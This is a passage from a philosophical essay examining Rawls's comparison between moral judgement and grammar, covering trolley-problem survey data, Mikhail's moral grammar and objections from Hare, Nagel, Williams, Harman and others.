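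That assumption affects how well the model fits the data. In another case, Victor throws a switch that drops the large man from the bridge. Only 10 per cent of participants thought Ian's act permissible, compared with 37 per cent for Victor's. Under the model, Ian commits three intentional batteries and Victor commits two, because Ian also touches the man. But Phelan doubts that ordinary people think Ian knowingly commits a separate battery by touching him. Without the extra battery, the model cannot explain the 27-point gap. Even with it, both acts break the same rule, and nothing in the rule explains why breaking it three times should be less acceptable than breaking it twice.

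### The survey evidence

Hauser and colleagues tested the approach with a website, the Moral Sense Test. More than 30,000 people from 120 countries visited it in its first year, and the first analysis of trolley cases covered about 5,000 of them, mostly from English-speaking countries. Each person read four trolley cases and a control question with an obvious answer. The analysis used only the first dilemma each person saw, because people might adjust later answers to agree with earlier ones.

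Of these respondents, 89 per cent said it was permissible to turn the trolley in a version of the bystander case, and 11 per cent said it was permissible to push the man off the footbridge. Hauser and colleagues also grouped people by country, religion, age, sex, ethnicity and education. The contrast appeared in every group large enough to test except a sample of 16 people from Ireland, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

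The bystander and footbridge cases differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Two further cases come close to isolating one difference. One is the loop case, with Ned at the switch. In the other, Oscar faces the same looping track, but a heavy object behind the man on the track slows the trolley, so the man's body is not needed. The man's death is a means for Ned and a side effect for Oscar. Fifty-five per cent said Ned may throw the switch, and 72 per cent said Oscar may.

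This 17-point difference is better evidence for double effect than the difference between the bystander and footbridge cases, but it is much smaller. Hauser and colleagues calculated that they needed 420 people to detect it reliably, compared with 12 for the bystander and footbridge cases. Few of their groups had 420 people. The difference held for both sexes, several age bands, Protestants, Catholics and people of no religion, but they did not test it within any single country.

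Hauser and colleagues also asked people who had judged two cases differently to explain why. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it gave any real factual difference between the cases as the reason. Only 30 per cent gave a sufficient explanation for the bystander and footbridge cases, and 13 per cent for Ned and Oscar. Others cited a gut feeling, or appealed to the number of lives in one case and the wrongness of killing in the other without reconciling the two. The researchers concluded that people judge by principles they cannot consciously access, as speakers do with grammar.

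The philosopher Jesse Prinz points out in *Resisting the Linguistic Analogy*, published alongside their chapter, that this follows only if the rules are justifying principles. Perhaps people have simple rules of differing strength, such as "killing someone intentionally is horrible" and "letting someone die is pretty bad". They could easily state these rules and still be unable to say why one outweighed the other in a particular case. A later study of about 300 people by the same team suggests that people have more access to some principles than to others. Participants judged harm worse when it came from an action rather than an omission, when the agent intended it as a means, and when it involved physical contact. In their explanations, about 80 per cent could identify the first distinction and 60 per cent the one about contact, but only 30 per cent the one about intention. Hardly any untrained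 speakers could identify the grammatical rule about gaps.

When Hauser and colleagues wrote, there was little evidence from outside the English-speaking internet. The anthropologist Frank Marlowe had begun asking Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania about stampeding elephants in place of trolleys, and his preliminary results resembled the online ones. The much larger 42-country survey by Awad and colleagues later put the cases in the same order, but about half of its respondents accepted the sacrifice on the footbridge, compared with 11 per cent in Hauser and colleagues' study. The later survey asked what the man should do instead of what he may do, which would be expected to lower acceptance. The order of the cases is therefore similar across studies, but a theory that predicts how many people will accept each act would need detailed information about who is answering and how the question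 is presented to them.

### Four assumptions

Using moral judgements as linguists use verdicts on sentences involves up to four assumptions:

1. A stable capacity produces the judgements.
2. Investigators can tell distortions apart from what the capacity itself delivers.
3. The capacity is similar enough across people for one theory to cover many of them.
4. What the capacity delivers settles what is correct.

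A descriptive theory built on the model of linguistics needs assumptions 1 to 3. Assumption 4 is the one that the normative use needs.

### Is there a stable capacity?

Much of the debate about the capacity has been over whether it is innate. In *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, Martin (2012) sets out Mikhail's argument that children acquire a moral sense so quickly and easily that the best explanation is an inborn programme for acquiring one. Chomsky had argued similarly that children hear too little speech, and too much of it faulty, to work out a grammar unaided. Phelan complains that Mikhail's book never examines the moral version of the argument at length, and Mikhail claimed only "modest support" for an innate moral faculty in his 2007 article.

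Prinz thinks the argument fails because children get far more help with morality than with grammar. Adults scold and punish them for moral mistakes, and speak angrily about other people's. On his account, a child whose parents are angry with her feels sad, comes to associate the sadness with what she did, and copies their anger when somebody else does it. This learning requires only general abilities to classify actions, feel emotions and imitate. In *Is Morality Innate*, Prinz accepts that people everywhere seem to have moral rules but denies that this shows the rules are inborn. A society whose members could freely kill one another would not last long, so surviving societies would have rules against killing whether or not the rules were inborn. Martin lists the philosopher Kim Sterelny among the others who think moral judgement relies on mental abilities that also serve other purposes.

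Ron Mallon argues in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out* that there is no evidence of a specialised moral faculty, and his objection would apply even if the capacity for moral judgement were innate. A principle can describe people's verdicts accurately without any part of the mind applying it. Mallon's example, taken from the philosopher Shaun Nichols, is the doctrine of double effect, which permits a harmful act only if the good outweighs the bad and the agent does not intend the bad. One mental system might weigh outcomes while another produces an aversion to intended harm, and together they would lead to the same verdicts without either containing the principle. Mallon also doubts that Rawls was describing mental processes. Rawls's theory concerns what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society, and nobody supposes that people unconsciously work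 out such an agreement whenever they judge something unjust.

In reply, Hauser and colleagues agree that describing the verdicts and finding the mechanism are separate tasks, and say the description has to come first. They also say that most of the machinery, such as the part that works out what an agent intended, serves purposes outside morality. In their view, only the principles that combine this information into a verdict are specific to the moral faculty, and they admit they cannot yet say whether the three principles in their later study are among them.

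Most of this dispute doesn't have to be resolved before judgements can be used as data. A learned capacity may be as stable as an inborn one, and a set of principles can predict verdicts whether or not it matches the mental process that produces them. Change over time is a more serious problem. Prinz observes that people adopt new moral values late in life, through religious conversion or feminist consciousness-raising, apparently without the struggle that adults have with a second language. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people who learn the principles behind their own verdicts will start to judge differently, whereas linguists who discover a rule of English go on talking as before. If so, publishing a successful moral grammar could change the judgements it describes. Retest studies measure a more ordinary kind of instability, in which people answer the same question differently on another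 day.

### Telling distortion from capacity

Linguists can explain away the mouse sentence because nobody thinks that running out of memory is part of knowing English. In ethics, it is often unclear which influences are distortions. Mallon imagines that people have evolved a mechanism that makes them judge a death as worse the more closely they are related to the victim. Rawls would presumably treat its effects as bias and discard them. A psychologist studying how moral judgement works would have to include them, because in this example favouring relatives is part of how it works. Hauser and colleagues replied to Mallon that they were agnostic about whether such biases belong to competence or performance.

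The same uncertainty applies to emotion. In the strong version of their theory, Hauser and colleagues treat emotion as part of performance. On this view, a person whose emotional circuits were switched off would still judge normally, even if she behaved badly. They later took part in a study of six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that links emotion to decisions. The patients judged many moral cases as other people do. But in difficult cases where an emotionally repellent act would save more lives, such as throwing a man off a bridge, they were more willing to approve of it. Hauser and colleagues took this to show that emotion may shape the input to the moral faculty in a narrow range of situations.

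Prinz, who holds that emotions partly constitute moral judgements, would say that the patients' capacity is damaged. Someone who regards emotion as a distortion could say that the patients judge the footbridge case more clearly than other people do. The data fit both descriptions, and no separate measurement comparable to the test of memory shows which is correct. Filtering out emotional judgements would therefore presuppose an answer to the footbridge case.

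Martin raises a similar difficulty. He cites evidence that men and women judge some cases differently and that people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group. Mikhail's rules do not account for these patterns. Martin concludes that either Mikhail attributes the wrong rules to people or grammar is the wrong model for moral judgement. A defender of Mikhail can call all these patterns performance errors, but needs a reason other than the rules' failure to predict them.

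### One theory for many people

Speakers of a language mostly agree about which sentences are grammatical, so linguists can often rely on their own judgements and find later that other speakers share them. Phelan objects that permissibility judgements are often much more divided, and that Mikhail's book does not explain why. Mikhail instead takes the most common answer to each case as the considered judgement, however narrow the majority.

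The loop case shows how much can depend on this decision. In the data that Phelan reports from the book, 52 per cent thought it impermissible for Ned to throw the switch and 62 per cent thought it permissible for Oscar. Taking the majority answer in each case gives the two different verdicts that double effect requires. But in Hauser and colleagues' sample, 55 per cent thought Ned's act permissible, so the same procedure yields the opposite considered judgement about Ned, and double effect gets the case wrong. The share who thought Ned's act permissible differs by only seven percentage points between the two samples, and that difference might come only from who answered.

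A linguist whose informants split almost evenly over a sentence would suspect that they speak different dialects. Rawls similarly allowed that people's principles in reflective equilibrium might divide along a few main lines. To test this, a researcher would have to check whether the people who excuse Ned also judge other cases by a consistent rule of their own. Hauser and colleagues analysed only each person's first answer, so their percentages cannot show whether such groups exist.

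Hauser and colleagues propose that cultures differ morally as languages do in Chomsky's theory, with everyone starting from the same principles and each culture setting a limited number of switches, called parameters. Prinz doubts that moral differences are so orderly. Cultures have permitted harm to animals, children, criminals, women, outsiders and the old, ranging from brief pain to death, and he sees no short list of settings that would produce this variety. Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob also argued in 2007 that concepts from formal grammar are of limited value for understanding moral diversity. Prinz expected cultures to differ by degrees, as they would if people learned norms suited to their circumstances. The 42-country results fit this better than they fit switches, since only the percentages varied. They also suggest that a theory of which acts people find *worse* could cover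 far more of humanity than a theory of which acts they find permissible.

### Where grammar has no room for error

Even a complete descriptive theory would not show whether assumption 4 is true. The assumption is harmless in grammar because only the rules that English speakers share make an English sentence correct. A whole community may have unusual grammar, but it cannot be mistaken about its own dialect. Prinz remarks that nobody goes to war with people who put nouns before adjectives, whereas each side in a moral conflict believes its own values are the only acceptable ones.

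One of Hauser and colleagues' own examples shows the difference. Some cultures have permitted or even required the killing of an adulterous wife, by her own relatives in some places and by her husband in others. Someone who studied morals as a grammarian studies language would record these as two local settings of a common rule about restoring honour, and would have no grounds for calling either a mistake. Hauser and colleagues use the comparison only to describe judgements, and hope only that a good description will help people who have to decide on policy. Philosophers including R. M. Hare, Peter Singer and Thomas Nagel have objected to extending it beyond description.

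## Objections to the comparison with grammar, and replies

Philosophers who object to Rawls's comparison mostly share one argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The settled judgements of a language's speakers determine what is correct in that language.
2. Settled moral judgements do not determine what is right.
3. So a theory that fits moral judgements is not thereby a theory of what is right.

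The conclusion follows from the second premise alone. If an act could be wrong even though everyone calmly approved of it, a theory could match everyone's approval and still be false about what is right. The first premise only explains why linguists don't face the same problem. So if a defender of the comparison shows that linguists sometimes overrule speakers, that makes grammar look more like ethics, but it doesn't show that fitting people's moral judgements is enough to make an ethical theory true. The conclusion also leaves open whether moral judgements are evidence of what is right.

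### A community that has always been wrong

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *Moral intuition and linguistic intuition* (2009), supports both premises by imagining a community whose members have always shared the same moral intuitions (judgements made before any theorising), all of which are mistaken. If everyone in the community thought it wrong to use birth control, there might still be nothing wrong with using it. He finds no counterpart in language. If Spanish speakers had always used and understood "arroz", their word for rice, to mean beef, it would mean beef, and none of them would be mistaken.

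Readers of the post objected to the linguistic half of the comparison. One argued that a language depends on how its speakers use it, not on their intuitions about it, since people often give bad definitions of words they use perfectly well. Richard Chappell, another philosopher, imagined a community in which everyone takes "whale" to mean a kind of giant fish. If they thought about it, they would admit that whales might turn out not to be fish, but nobody ever thinks about it. Chappell concluded that they are all wrong about what their own word means.

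Sinhababu answered that we could settle what the word means by asking these speakers one question: what would they say if whales turned out to be descended from land animals? If they insist that whales have to be fish, "whale" means a kind of fish in their language. If they say that whales would not be fish after all, it never meant that. He accepted that he should have written about people's linguistic dispositions, which include the answers they would give to questions nobody has asked them.

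Chappell's example concerns the meaning of a word, and a lasting mistake about syntax is harder to construct. English speakers might all believe that a sentence must not end with a preposition, yet regularly end sentences with one. Their own speech would then show that they were wrong about the rule. But if they also avoided such sentences and rejected them on reflection, the rule would be part of their language. The first premise therefore holds in an amended form, in which speakers' practice and their reflective judgements together determine what is correct.

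Chappell then proposed the same amendment for morality. Some philosophers hold that moral truth is what people would judge if they had all the facts and thought clearly. On that view, the community that condemns birth control resembles the one that misunderstands "whale", because more thought would expose the error in both cases. Sinhababu doubted this. A firm follower of Kant could know every relevant fact, think clearly, and still refuse to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Any process that changed this man's mind would have to replace his moral outlook, so the resulting judgement would depend little on his original views. Most speakers can correct a mistake about their language with a moment's thought, but nobody knows how much thought would correct a shared moral mistake, or whether any amount would.

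The imagined community might be using "wrong" with a different meaning rather than making a mistake. Another reader of the post replied that translators can look at how people use the word. If people try to stop one another from doing whatever they call "wrong", and most of their other uses of the word make sense when translated that way, it probably means what it means in English. Bernard Williams observes in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* that if people from another culture seem to deny a mathematical truth, the natural response is to look for a better translator, but nobody assumes a bad translation just because foreigners hold different ethical beliefs.

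The example will not persuade someone who thinks that being wrong is nothing more than being condemned by one's community. They will say that birth control is wrong in that community, and that Sinhababu has assumed otherwise.

### Anthropology and advice

R. M. Hare objected in a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice* that Rawls had changed the subject. He thought it proper to test a grammar against what careful speakers say, because their intuitions are ultimately authoritative. But the only moral theories that anyone could test this way, he argued, are "anthropological theories about what, in general, people think one ought to do". Peter Singer, in a 1974 article on Sidgwick and reflective equilibrium, objected that a system of people's moral judgements gives no guidance on how to act. Suppose a woman in Sinhababu's community wonders whether she may use birth control. The best theory of her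 community's judgements would predict that her neighbours, and probably she herself, will disapprove, but she already knew that and still wonders whether she may use it.

Mikhail replies that Hare misunderstood what the comparison was for. Mikhail distinguishes five problems, and the comparison concerns two of them, descriptive adequacy (which principles people have) and explanatory adequacy (how they acquire them). Rawls treated justifying principles as a further problem and had a more complicated approach to it. Mikhail adds that describing people's moral sense accurately was a central concern of moral philosophers long before Rawls.

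This defence of Rawls is fairly convincing, but it grants much of what Hare said, since Mikhail assigns such theories to cognitive science much as Hare assigned them to anthropology. Phelan expects ethicists to find this the most controversial theme of Mikhail's book, because it treats Rawls's early work, including *A Theory of Justice*, as primarily moral psychology. He also notes that Mikhail's replies to the critics depend on this reading.

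Mikhail's other reply concedes less. He holds that a good description of considered judgements is presumptively normative, which means that people may treat its principles as justified unless they find a reason not to. If so, Singer's objection fails too, because a person deciding how to act could follow those principles by default. The presumption seems reasonable because people form considered judgements in conditions that usually help them to judge well. But the members of Sinhababu's community could be calm, well informed and disinterested when they condemn birth control. The presumption would then support their mistaken judgement, and since they all agree, none of them is likely to find the reason to reject it. Mikhail therefore still needs separate grounds for thinking that calm, well-informed people tend to make correct moral judgements.

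Prevett (1990), in *In Defense of a Linguistic Model for Reflective Equilibrium in Ethics*, answers Hare more boldly by arguing that the evidence for a theory need not be its subject. A grammar is a theory of a language, and speakers' judgements are evidence about that language. These judgements can be mistaken but rarely are, because nobody could communicate in a language without having absorbed most of its rules. When a string of words breaks the rules speakers have absorbed, they usually find it hard to understand and judge it ungrammatical. A moral theory could likewise be about right and wrong, with people's judgements serving as evidence for it.

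The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that even a grammar cannot use speakers' judgements as evidence without describing their minds. In his view, something is evidence for a theory only if the theory explains it, and a grammar can explain speakers' judgements only by describing their minds. Prevett replies that explaining a judgement can mean explaining either what is judged or why someone judged it. If a woman judges that her neighbour has died, a doctor can explain the death by its cause. Explaining why she made the judgement is a different task, which might involve her beliefs about the signs of death. A moral theory could similarly explain why breaking a promise is wrong without explaining how anyone came to think so.

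Prevett's distinction is a good answer to Hare, who assumes that a theory checked against judgements has to be about judgements. It also bears on a broader criticism by Esteves and Glenday (2010), who conclude in *Kant, Chomsky e Rawls* that Rawls's parallel fails partly because the data of moral philosophy differ completely in nature from those of linguistics. Their claim about the data seems too strong for a descriptive theory, since a psychologist can record verdicts on acts much as a linguist records verdicts on sentences. The difference appears when someone uses the verdicts as evidence of what is right.

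Prevett then needs a moral equivalent of her explanation of why speakers are reliable. She suggests that some moral norms help to keep societies stable, because gross inequality tends to cause unrest among those who suffer from it, provided they are able to act on their own behalf. People would therefore have learned over time to recognise fair norms with some accuracy. The proviso matters because slave-owning societies lasted for centuries by denying slaves the ability to act for themselves, and their free members learned norms that protected slavery. At best, her argument connects people's judgements with social stability, not with rightness. A speaker who got most of her grammar wrong would soon not be understood, but a person can hold badly mistaken moral views all her life and still get along with neighbours who share them.

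### Changing the judgements to suit the theory

The central argument against the comparison, which Thomas Nagel made in his 1973 review of Rawls, is that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but whatever ordinary people agree in condemning is not necessarily wrong. He concluded that an ethical theory can be so plausible in itself that people change their moral intuitions to agree with it. He thought a linguistic theory doesn't change linguistic intuitions, because its final test is whether it explains the data.

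Mikhail replies that native speakers' judgements are not always decisive in linguistics either. Linguists overrule the many speakers who reject the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog. They also cannot separate competence from performance errors before theorising, because what counts as an error depends partly on which grammar best explains the rest of the data. Mikhail argues that Nagel overlooked both this feature of linguistics and Rawls's use of the distinction between competence and performance, which lets a moral theorist discard judgements that do not reflect a person's moral capacity.

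He is right about linguistics, and Nagel's contrast is too simple as it stands. A reader who works out how the mouse sentence is built may come to accept it, so an explanation can sometimes change a linguistic judgement. But a linguist who overrules a reader's first reaction appeals to rules the reader already follows in shorter sentences, and does not ask her to adopt better ones. English might be simpler if people could say "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", but that gives nobody a reason to say it. By contrast, a person who stops condemning birth control because she has come to accept that harmless acts are permissible may be giving up a rule she had been applying correctly, and may also think she was wrong to hold it.

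Norman Daniels made this the centre of his own objection in 1980. Prevett reports that Daniels conceded that the linguistic model allows some revision, since a theorist can set aside judgements distorted by inattention or self-interest. The remaining judgements describe the person's moral competence, but Daniels denied that principles are justified just because they describe somebody's competence correctly. A man who grew up believing that promises to foreigners do not bind may be attentive and consistent, and have nothing to gain in the cases he judges. His verdicts would then express his competence, but Daniels wanted moral theory to be able to challenge them, for example by drawing on a background theory of what persons are. He therefore thought that grammar was at most a model for narrow reflective equilibrium, and that natural science was a better comparison for ethics.

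Prevett replies that linguists also rely on background theories, such as psychologists' accounts of memory, so they do more than fit rules to verdicts. Prevett adds that the background moral theories Daniels wanted to use are often in dispute. People who disagree about which acts are right may hope to settle the matter with a theory of which lives are valuable, but they may disagree about that too. In that case, theories of how self-interest or class bias distorts judgement might produce more agreement.

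That is a good reason to study distortion, but it does not answer Daniels, because "distortion" can mean two things. A verdict may depart from what the person's own capacity would normally produce, or it may depart from what is true. The two nearly coincide in grammar, but in ethics a verdict can be distorted in one sense and not the other, as with the man who thinks he may break his word to foreigners. Psychology alone can detect only the first kind of distortion.

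Scott Kimbrough draws the same distinction in discussing work on moral responsibility by the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe. In one model they describe, people's ordinary criteria imply that nobody is responsible for an act that earlier causes made inevitable, and blaming someone for such an act is an error caused by emotion. Kimbrough stresses that "error" here has a purely psychological meaning. The blame departs from the system that normally produces judgements of responsibility, but Nichols and Knobe do not claim that this proves the blame mistaken. Mikhail's appeal to competence and performance therefore shows that moral theorists, like linguists, may discard some data, but not that the remaining judgements are true.

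Mikhail's chapter on Ronald Dworkin describes him as one of the few early commentators with any enthusiasm for the comparison. In a 1973 essay, "The Original Position", Dworkin set out two ways of thinking about moral intuitions. On the natural model, they are clues to moral facts, as bones are clues to the shape of an extinct animal. On the constructive model, they are like bones that a sculptor happens to find together, around which he carves whatever animal fits them best. The models differ on what to do with a strong intuition that no acceptable principle will fit. Under the natural model, a person may keep it and hope that somebody will find the missing principle, as an astronomer keeps an observation he cannot yet explain. Under the constructive model, an official who has to act on publicly stated principles must give the intuition up. Dworkin argued that reflective equilibrium cannot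 belong to the natural model because it allows people to discard intuitions in this way.

Mikhail calls this a false antithesis and says that neither model describes what Rawls was doing. He thinks Rawls was describing a capacity in people's minds, and he may well be right about that. But Dworkin's official still has a reason to give up an undistorted judgement if she cannot state a principle behind it and apply that principle to everyone. Grammar has no such requirement. Williams notes that when a verdict fits no general rule, a linguist can record it as an isolated fact about the language. English speakers say "went" instead of "goed", and nobody asks them to justify the exception. A judge who fined one motorist twice as much as another, and could say only that it felt right, would have to find a reason or change the fine.

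### When two people's judgements conflict

Williams accepts part of the comparison. Words such as "theft" and "cruel" have complicated conditions of use, so competent speakers have linguistic intuitions about when they apply. People who agree on the clear cases of theft can argue sensibly about a doubtful one. But these words differ between cultures and change over time, and people can criticise the way of classifying acts that comes with them. Someone can know how to apply a word for unchaste women, for instance, without thinking that unchastity is a fault.

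Williams thinks the comparison is much weaker when people simply say what is right in a particular case. He agrees that they must have learned something that lets them respond to new cases, but he doubts that it has to be a rule. Aristotle thought that people with a similar upbringing learn to see that one case is like another without a formula for the likeness. If Aristotle was right, Mikhail's argument from an unlimited number of new cases shows only that some finite ability produces the verdicts, not that anyone could write that ability down as a short list of principles.

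Williams's main objection concerns conflicts between intuitions. Many Scots accept "The car needs washed", but many Londoners do not. A linguist can record two dialects without deciding between them. If a single speaker hesitates, she may have grown up with both dialects, or the language may leave the case open. Moral conflicts are different because an unusual moral outlook often affects other people, who will not ignore it. Historians and sociologists can explain why people disagree, but Williams thinks an ethical theory aims to do more, and has to give people a compelling reason to accept one intuition and reject another. He asks where a theory could get the authority to do so.

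Prevett replies that the linguistic model does supply such a reason. On that model, people should believe a theory if it accounts for most of their judgements and there is independent evidence that something has distorted the ones it contradicts. This reply works well for a landlord's views on rent. It helps less with the loop case, where respondents split almost evenly over whether Ned may turn the trolley and nobody has found a distortion that affects only one side.

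Williams describes one situation in which the question of authority has an answer. The people in it are permanently committed to living together in one society, and they want agreement more than they want to express their different outlooks. They would not be satisfied if one group's beliefs simply dominated, and they want principles they can state in public and use to settle later disputes. Such people can reasonably adjust principles and intuitions to each other, as Rawls recommends, and save as many intuitions as they can. The objection that their intuitions may be only local beliefs would miss the point, because the intuitions only have to be theirs, not correct in some ultimate sense.

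This comes closer to the linguist's position than anything in Mikhail's replies, since the group's own convictions have authority for the group. But it depends on knowing who belongs to the group. Moral concern extends to foreigners, and eventually to anyone people might have to make an agreement with. As the group widens, its members can rely less on convictions peculiar to one society, and Williams thinks this leaves them very little to build a theory from. A linguist can avoid the problem by saying which dialect she is describing, but people deciding how to treat outsiders cannot settle the matter by consulting only themselves.

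### Doubts about speakers' judgements

So far both sides have assumed that speakers' judgements are good evidence in linguistics. Santana (2016), in *Evidence and Formal Models in the Linguistic Sciences*, argues that linguistic intuitions do not generally qualify as scientific evidence. He relies on a restrictive account of scientific evidence and supports his case with existing studies and an experiment of his own. He considers whether intuitions might qualify because they are fruitful, have the right kind of origin or are reliable, and finally gives them a different role in linguistics. Many linguists do use intuitions as evidence, and Santana himself notes the preference for them over other data in the formal study of syntax and meaning.

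If Santana is right, the comparison loses some of its appeal. It attracted Prevett partly because linguists give credence to the judgements of untrained people, who are not reporting anything they have observed. Moral philosophers could therefore point to a respectable science that did the same. On Santana's account, linguists should not have relied on these judgements, at least not as evidence.

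His conclusion does not undermine the amended first premise, since a language can depend on how people speak even if their opinions about sentences are a poor guide to it. The conclusion would also do less harm to linguistics than a similar one would do to ethics. Linguists can turn to recordings of speech, or measure reaction times and eye movements. Psychologists of morality can likewise watch what people do and time their answers, but this will not show whether an act is right, and if Ross was correct, ethics has no evidence more direct than moral judgements.

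### Who can accept the comparison in full

How far a speaker can be wrong about her language depends on what a language is, which linguists and philosophers disagree about. Santana describes three conceptions of language, as something in individual minds, something social or an abstract pattern. On Chomsky's psychological conception, a speaker can misreport the grammar in her head, but the grammar itself cannot be incorrect. Daniel Lassiter describes a rival view on which a language belongs to a community and its standards of correctness are partly independent of any one speaker. On that view, a person can use a word wrongly all her life because the rest of the community uses it differently.

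Each of these conceptions has a moral counterpart. Philosophers who think moral truth depends on a person's own standards can treat that person's considered judgements as Chomsky treats a speaker's verdicts. Those who think it depends on a community's standards can accept that individuals make moral mistakes, but not that the whole community does. Both groups can reject the second premise and accept the comparison in full, although they still have to answer Singer's question about why anyone should follow those standards.

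A serious objection to the communal view is that it implies the first person in a slave-owning society to say that slavery was wrong was mistaken, just as the first person to use "arroz" for beef would be, and became right only once enough people agreed. Its defenders can reply that a community's deeper standards may condemn its own practices, so the reformer was pointing out what her neighbours' own beliefs implied. This reply helps in some cases, but not in a community like Sinhababu's if its deeper standards are mistaken too.

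Philosophers who equate moral truth with the verdicts of ideally informed and clear-thinking people can accept the comparison in part. They agree that judgement determines what is right, but this ideal judgement may be far from anything people now think. Those who hold, with Ross, that moral facts are independent of opinion cannot accept the comparison as an account of moral truth. They can still use the linguist's methods if they separately defend the reliability of people's verdicts. For anyone who thinks a whole community can be morally mistaken, four differences between grammar and morality remain after the replies.

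| | Grammar | Morality | What the replies achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Speakers' practice and reflective verdicts determine what is correct | A community can agree on a verdict after reflection and still be wrong | They show that speakers' first reactions are not decisive, but correctness still depends on the speakers |
| Revisability | A linguist corrects verdicts that misreport the speaker's own rules | A person can also reject a rule that she has applied correctly | They explain how to remove distorted judgements, but not how to criticise an undistorted outlook |
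| Conflict between persons | Two speakers may have two dialects, both correct | If one person says that an act is permissible and another that it is wrong, they cannot both be right | Evidence of distortion resolves some conflicts and leaves others |
| Dependence on reasons | An exception such as "went" needs no justification | People who treat two similar cases differently owe a reason | Mikhail disputes Dworkin's reading of Rawls, but the demand for a reason remains |

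## Whether a moral judgement is evidence of what is right

Ross's comparison with natural science may show how a moral judgement could be evidence of something beyond the people who make it. Scientists treat thermometer readings as evidence of temperature, even though the readings are sometimes false. A comparison with grammar offers little help on this question.

Haji (1983), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium Theory and Moral Justification*, suggests three reasons why scientists may test a theory against observation reports. The reports may be what the theory sets out to explain, they may be credible, or they may indicate what the world is like. The first reason suits a descriptive theory of morality, but Haji argues that it does not carry over to justifying a moral theory. The other two might carry over, but then the judgements themselves need justification before they can justify anything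 else.

### When a verdict changes the odds

Like any other finding, a verdict of "wrong" is evidence only if people are more likely to give it when the act is wrong than when it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds after the verdict = odds before × P("wrong" | the act is wrong) / P("wrong" | the act is not wrong)

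Suppose a judge condemns 80 per cent of wrong acts and 20 per cent of acts that are not wrong. A listener thinks a certain act is as likely to be wrong as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. When the judge condemns the act, the listener multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.2, which makes them 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Now suppose another judge condemns 80 per cent of acts of both kinds. The ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. This judge condemns as many wrong acts as the first, but his verdicts carry no information because he condemns acts that are not wrong equally often.

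The listener's initial estimate matters too. If the listener had thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that the act was wrong, the first judge's verdict would raise that estimate to about 4 per cent.

Several judges can provide much stronger evidence than one. If five judges of the first kind all condemn the act, and they judge independently, the listener multiplies by 4 five times and reaches odds of 1,024 to 1. Independence means that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, which the best-known theorems about majority votes by juries also assume. If all five are repeating what the same teacher told them, and the teacher is right as often as the first judge, the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as for one judge.

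In ethics nobody knows these percentages. The dispute is about whether there is any reason to think that the ratio is above 1.

### The cat and the proton

Gilbert Harman raised the best-known doubt about whether moral judgements are evidence of what is right in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of his book *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He first considers the principle that it is always better for five people to live and one to die than the reverse. If a doctor can save either five accident victims or one who is more badly injured, saving the five seems right, which confirms the principle. If a doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man for his organs, doing so would surely be wrong, which disconfirms it. But these tests compare the principle only with people's feelings about imagined cases. Harman asks whether anyone can test a moral principle against the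 world, as scientists test theirs.

He concedes a good deal to those who think moral judgements are evidence of what is right. If you turned a corner and saw some children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, you would see that this was wrong without having to work it out. You would see it as wrong only because you already hold moral views, but all observation depends on what the observer already believes. Nobody could see children burning a cat without knowing what children, cats and fire are. When an observation conflicts with a theory, in ethics as in science, people sometimes revise the theory and sometimes decide that the observation was mistaken.

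According to Harman, the difference lies in what explains the observation. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The thought supports his theory only because the best explanation of it includes a real proton that caused the trail. If his training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, it would not be evidence of one. Someone who sees the children burning the cat thinks "That's wrong" because they really are burning it and because she has a certain moral sensibility. Adding that the act really is wrong seems to contribute nothing to the explanation.

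Harman notes that "observation" can mean either what somebody observes or the event of her observing it. If it is a fact that burning a cat is wrong, that fact supports the principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong. The event of somebody thinking it wrong seems to be evidence only about her. Harman considers children who burn a cat because it is wrong, so that the wrongness might seem to cause what an observer sees. He answers that the children's *belief* that it is wrong explains what they do. He also compares ethics with mathematics. Numbers do not cause anyone's observations either, but physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. Harman can find no observation whose explanation needs a purely moral assumption in the same way.

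Course notes on Harman from Pomona College offer some historical support. In a letter from about 1645, an officer in a town besieged during the English Civil War described how his side tied lighted match to dogs, cats and worn-out horses and drove them at the enemy. He called it "recreation". The notes acknowledge that the soldiers may have been laughing at the confusion they caused, but the letter does suggest that a person's upbringing has much to do with how she reacts to a burning cat. Judgements shaped by upbringing could still be evidence of what is right, since some upbringings might make people better at recognising wrong acts.

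The same notes describe an experiment that surprised Ernest Rutherford. He expected alpha particles to pass through thin metal with only small deflections, but a few came straight back, and he concluded that most of an atom's mass lies in a tiny nucleus. His theory had not determined what he would observe. A moral verdict can be surprising too. Someone who has always believed in saving the greater number may be startled by how firmly she rejects cutting up the man in Room 306. Her reaction clearly does not come from the principle she professes, but it may come from some other part of her upbringing, an explanation Harman could accept.

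### Would she have thought so anyway?

In "Moral Explanations", the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied that people explain things by moral facts all the time. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) describes two of his examples. Midshipman Woodworth was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, travellers trapped in the Sierra Nevada, and a historian might explain his failure by saying that he was "no damned good". Slavery was old, but vigorous opposition to it arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and French- and English-speaking North America. Sturgeon thought this was partly because slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

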